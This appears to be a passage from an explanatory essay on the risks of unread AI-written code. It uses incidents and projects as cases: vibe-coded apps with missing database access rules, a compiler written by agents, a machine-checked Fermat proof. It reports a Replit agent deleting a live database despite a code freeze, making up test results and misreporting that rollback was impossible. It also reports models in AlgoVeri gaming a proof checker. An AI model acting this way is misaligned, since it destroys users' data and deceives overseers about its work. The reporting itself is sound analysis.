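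Lemkin relied on what the app displayed and what the agent told him, and neither was reliable. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after the business community Lemkin founded, lists reports that the agent had produced fake data and fabricated test results. The agent also told him that the deletion couldn't be undone. Lemkin seemed to believe it, according to The Stack, which notes that Replit's quick-start guide describes a rollback that reverses database changes. Replit recovered the data.

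Reading the app's code wouldn't have saved the database, because the agent deleted it directly. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still change live data. If the agent had been working on a copy, or had read-only access to the live database, ignoring the instruction would have done no harm.

The case became public because Lemkin posted about it on X, and most of what is known comes from him. The rest comes from the agent, which, when he questioned it, admitted to running unauthorised commands. That admission is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, since the agent was wrong about the rollback. Fortune calls Lemkin a software engineer, which other accounts don't, but being able to read code would have made little difference here.

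Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent began destroying the site's live environment, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev could have approved every line of the new site and still lost the old data. Ordinary backups address this kind of harm, as do the automatic reviewers of agents' actions at OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier.

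### Websites without access rules

Lovable builds websites from a description. Many of its sites keep their data in Supabase, an outside database service, and each visitor's browser contacts that database directly, using a key that anyone can copy from the page's source. The key is supposed to be public. Rules inside the database, called row-level security, protect the data by determining what each visitor may read or change. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Lovable-Apps* that if these rules are missing or too broad, anyone with the key can read everyone's data.

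This is nearly the same flaw as the clinic's, and clicking through the pages wouldn't reveal it either.

Sites made with Lovable often lacked adequate access rules, so outsiders could read personal data without logging in. On some sites they could also add or change data, according to Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) dates the discovery of the flaw to 20 March 2025. Social media posts collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* page put the number of affected sites at 170 of 1,645, or about one in ten.

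Somebody who knew Supabase could have found the problem in minutes by looking at the database's rules or requesting a table without logging in. Many of the sites' builders presumably didn't know to do either. Lovable also reassured users in April 2025 that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", Semafor reports, although the company acknowledged that a badly configured Supabase database could expose data. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told Semafor that a site can safely connect users directly to a database, but that the odds of getting it right are "extremely low".

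Lovable disputes that the flaw is its responsibility. According to *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Even if that is legally right, it leaves the check to the person least able to do it. Lovable later said it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security", in a post quoted in Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*.

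Lovable now runs a quick scan whenever a user publishes a site, partly to look for missing access rules. A deeper scan runs only if the user starts it. A scan can easily find a table that has no rule, but it may miss a rule that doesn't match what Palmer calls the "business logic", meaning who the owner wants to have access.

The problem persisted into 2026. In an analysis published in November and summarised by Cornelißen, the German security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive, 34,545 of which used Supabase. On 24,664 sites, the first page sent database records to a visitor who hadn't logged in, and on 7,403 of those the records included email addresses.

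Not all of those 7,403 sites, 30% of the 24,664, were leaking private data. Some of the addresses were test data or public contact details, and many sites are meant to send records to strangers, as a shop does with its price list. The archive isn't a representative sample, and Crissy Field sells security checks, so it has a commercial interest in finding leaks. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for some of what the researchers could read, such as more than 1,000 records with passport numbers. Supabase has made its default settings stricter for new projects, but existing tables keep their old permissions.

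### Moltbook and a homemade patient system

The clearest case from 2026 is Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. Its founder said publicly that he hadn't written any of the code. The security company Wiz then found that a misconfigured Supabase database let anyone read and change the live data, according to *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), a Chinese article about the risks of mass-produced apps. The database held 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents and 1.5 million access tokens, which anyone could have used to pose as any agent on the site.

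The founder could have hired someone to check the database, using the same test that the Lovable sites needed. Instead, he released the site, which visibly worked. A security firm later found the problem, but someone else may have found it earlier and kept quiet.

An incident in Switzerland resembles the booking page case even more closely, though it is less well documented. widal's *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering* retells an account by the developer Tobias Brunner. Someone watched a video about building software with AI, had an agent make a patient management system, imported all their patients' data and put the system on the open internet. The system also sent recordings of appointments to two AI services for summaries. Brunner had full access to every patient's record within 30 minutes, because the checks on who could see what ran in the visitor's browser, where they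 can be bypassed.

A competent person reading the code would have noticed this at once, and would probably have asked whether patients had agreed to their recordings being sent to outside companies. Consent is a separate issue from coding errors. The feature did what its builder wanted, so it would have passed a test of whether it worked.

Other exposures came from a sharing setting. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found about 5,000 publicly accessible apps and other files containing sensitive corporate data. Some of the AI coding tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting. More than 35,000 apps built with the coding agent Grok Build were also reachable without a login, which Cyberdine Systems' *Grok Build* attributes to how people shared them.

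The table separates the cases by whether reading would have helped.

| Case | Would a competent reader of the code have caught it? | What else could have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replit and Grigorev | No, the agent acted on live systems | Limited permissions (backups would have limited the damage) |
| Lovable sites and Moltbook | Yes, if they also read the database's access rules | Requesting data without logging in |
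| Swiss patient system | Yes | Requesting another patient's record |
| Publicly shared apps | Probably not, the setting was outside the code | Private by default |

The clinic owner could deal with the first and last rows without programming skill, by asking the host about backups and opening the page in a browser that isn't logged in. The middle rows need someone to read the code or think of a test.

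### A compiler checked against another compiler

A compiler translates code that people write into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write one for the programming language C. He wanted it built from scratch and able to compile the Linux operating system. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks for just under $20,000.

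Carlini had the skill to read the code, but reading 100,000 lines would have taken a very long time. He explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that most of his effort went into the tests and other feedback that kept the agents on track. He gave the agents existing compiler test suites and had them compile well-known programs. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes.

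The most useful check came from GCC, a compiler that programmers have relied on for decades. Linux consists of many files, so when it fails to run, it's hard to tell which one the new compiler got wrong. Carlini's test program therefore compiled a random selection of files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If Linux ran, the fault wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed down the fault. The agents also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

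The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites and could build a working Linux for three types of processor. For one of them, Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for a piece of start-up code, and the code Claude's compiler produced took up more than 60, so the compiler hands that piece to GCC. Carlini disclosed this and calls it cheating, but someone who checked only whether Linux started would have missed it. He warns that the checks must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem, which fits the earlier evidence on models that game tests.

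Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, published a review of the code after its release and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*.

### Two hundred thousand programs overnight

John Regehr's research group makes tools that test compilers by generating random programs. The worst fault such a tool can find is a miscompilation, in which the compiler reports no error but produces a program that does the wrong thing. One of the tools, YARPGen, can predict what each of its programs should print. Testers using Csmith compare the results from two compilers because it can't make that prediction.

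Somebody had already tried both tools on Claude's compiler. The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but those suites didn't contain the kind of program Csmith generates. It silently miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and five of 101 from YARPGen.

Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen in a loop. Each time it found a miscompilation, he used another tool to shrink the failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs produced no miscompilations. He switched to Csmith and got the same result with another 200,000.

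If the compiler still got more than about one in 67,000 such programs wrong, a run of 200,000 with no errors would happen less than 5% of the time. The Csmith run is the more persuasive of the two because Codex had made its fixes in response to YARPGen's programs only. If those fixes had worked only for YARPGen's programs, Csmith should still have found errors.

The tools generate only part of the C language, and Regehr has no doubt that more bugs remain in the rest. He describes the 11 he found as basic mistakes that a programmer makes without reading the language standard closely. Most involved the difference between signed numbers, which can be negative, and unsigned ones. The same 32 bits can represent 3,357,492,005 as an unsigned number or −937,475,291 as a signed one. Regehr couldn't say whether Codex's fixes were good beyond the fact that they worked, and wrote that he didn't "care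 to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler".

Regehr's judgement was still necessary. In one case the shrunken test program broke the rules of C, so it had no correct output, and Codex made a badly misguided change to the compiler to try to accommodate it. Regehr noticed and threw the change away.

Tests could do this much because C has a published standard, decades of test suites and several trusted compilers that can supply the right answer for almost any program. The clinic owner has nothing like these for the booking page. Agents could send it 200,000 random requests in a night, but without a list of who may see what, they couldn't tell which replies were wrong. They also couldn't compare the replies with those of a trusted program, as was possible with GCC, because no other booking page already applies this clinic's rules.

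### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Even 200,000 tests cover only a sample of cases, whereas a machine-checked proof covers all of them. Such a proof can also spare people from reading the code. The author writes it in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms, the few assumptions the system starts from. The kernel applies the same rules to proofs written by people and by AI, and its check doesn't depend on the author's care or honesty.

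In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. A reviewer had found a critical gap in the version he presented in 1993, two months into checking it.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof that AI agents wrote in 11 days. The proof has 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, which would take five months to read at one line per second without a break. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

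The platform the agents used marked the theorem as proved on the eleventh day, but it had only checked each piece separately, assuming that the statements the piece relied on were true. An agent advised the team to describe the result as "pending the independent re-check". Over the next two days the team recompiled every piece and then built the whole proof as one project. The build would fail if any piece was missing or relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently in another programming language, also accepted the proof.

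After that, people still had to read the statement and the definitions behind it, a much smaller but necessary job. Without the word "positive", the theorem would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If somebody had defined "power" wrongly, the kernel could have accepted a valid proof of a different claim. Fermat's theorem is an easy case because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic also explains in its announcement that a tool confirmed that the statement in the proof was the one fixed in advance, and that the build derived from this statement the version in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

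Along the way, the agents proved special cases of several famous theorems. According to the documentation, none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". Someone who saw only a famous name marked "proved" could therefore think the general theorem had been proved. Using special cases doesn't weaken the final result, since the kernel checked that they were enough. Before working on a statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early.

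### A false proof that Lean accepted

People also have to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof, a few lines long, that the proof checker Lean marked as correct. The security company had found a bug in a Lean function that extracts a piece of a text. When the requested piece lay extremely far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it wasn't, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from a contradiction.

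The trick worked only because the proof used an option that tells Lean to trust the results of compiled code, not because of a fault in the kernel. Lean records that option as an extra axiom, so anyone who asks for the list of axioms sees four instead of three. A careful user therefore has to read that list as well as the statement, but both fit on one screen. Anthropic's proof doesn't use the option. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

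### Stating the clinic's rule

Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem around 1637, and mathematicians had centuries to agree on what it meant. For the booking page, somebody first has to think of the rule that patients see only their own appointments, and the flaw existed because nobody had. Without that rule, an agent asked to prove the page correct could prove that cancelled appointments free up their slots and that no two patients get the same time, and the page would still show anyone's appointment to anyone.

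Once the owner has thought of the rule, a formal version might be: for every user u, every request r and every appointment a, if the reply to r reveals anything about a, then a belongs to u. Someone still has to decide what everyday words such as "reveals" and "belongs" mean here.

| Word in the rule | A question the owner must settle | What happens with the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Patient" | Does the rule apply to the receptionist too? | The receptionist can't see the day's schedule |
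| "Own" | Does a child's appointment belong to the parent who booked it? | The parent can't cancel it, or an ex-partner can read it |
| "Sees" | Does a slot marked "taken" reveal an appointment? | No calendar of free times can satisfy the rule |
| "Appointment" | Does it include the bill and the doctor's notes? | The proof doesn't cover the most private records |

The owner can answer all of these questions, even though they couldn't read the formal rule. A helpful agent might write several versions of the rule, find cases where the versions give different results, and ask about those cases in plain words. This lets a person without programming skill check part of a specification, but only for differences the agent has thought of.

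A correct rule can also be incomplete. A page that shows every visitor an error message satisfies the clinic's rule, because it reveals nothing. The owner would notice that failure immediately, but less obvious omissions could go unnoticed for years. For example, the rule covers only reading, so a page could satisfy it while letting patients cancel each other's appointments.

A proof covers only the system it describes. On a site like those Lovable builds, an attacker can bypass the page because anyone with the public key can contact the database directly. A proof that the page's code requests only a patient's own appointments would be valid, but every record would still be open. The proof has to include the database and its access rules, and the live site's settings have to match those in the proof.

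### Proofs about AI-written programs

Proofs have been rare in software because they take so much effort to write, but that effort is falling quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself but needed an expert as its "project manager". In the Fermat proof, the agents managed most of the project themselves. The same kind of tool works on software such as cryptographic libraries and compilers as well as on mathematics, so the effort of writing proofs may soon matter much less than the quality of the statements being proved.

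The evidence on AI-written code is less encouraging about statements. Some models in *AlgoVeri* got past a proof checker by assuming a contradiction or substituting a simpler algorithm. A user can catch the first trick by reading the list of assumptions, as with the false Fermat proof. The second works only when the specification is incomplete, because the checker has only the specification to go on.

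Software also changes more often than theorems do. When the Fermat project moved to a newer version of Lean and its library, 26% of the files holding the main proofs changed, and 19% needed individual repairs. These figures come from Claude's own assessment of its work. A clinic that changes its booking page every month would face similar repairs on a far smaller scale. Agents can make the repairs, and nobody has to read them, since the checker rejects any that fail. But if a change to the page also requires changing the rule, the owner has to look at the rule again.

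### How often unread code fails

These cases don't show how often unread code fails, because apps that work, and apps whose leaks nobody discovers, rarely make the news. If people published 100,000 apps without reading the code and journalists reported ten disasters, readers couldn't tell from those reports whether 100 of the apps had leaked data or 10,000 had.

The successes are just as unrepresentative. Carlini had given the same task to earlier Claude models, which either barely produced a working compiler or produced one that couldn't compile large projects. Several attempts at the Fermat proof failed before one succeeded. Both projects also had expert staff, a large budget and an unusually good way to check the result.

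Audits of many apps come closer than individual cases to giving a failure rate. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. But a vulnerability can be anything from a trivial weakness to an open database, and many never lead to harm. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) selects "high-quality" applications before a team of AI agents audits their code, so its results may not apply to an app that a clinic owner made in an afternoon.

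The 2025 scan of Lovable sites is easier to interpret because it looked for one serious flaw in a known number of sites. However, the 170 exposed sites were ones that Lovable's users had put on display, and some may have held nothing private. The scan also had no comparison group. Human programmers forget access rules too, so testing whether unread AI code is worse would require running the same scan on similar sites that people had written or reviewed.
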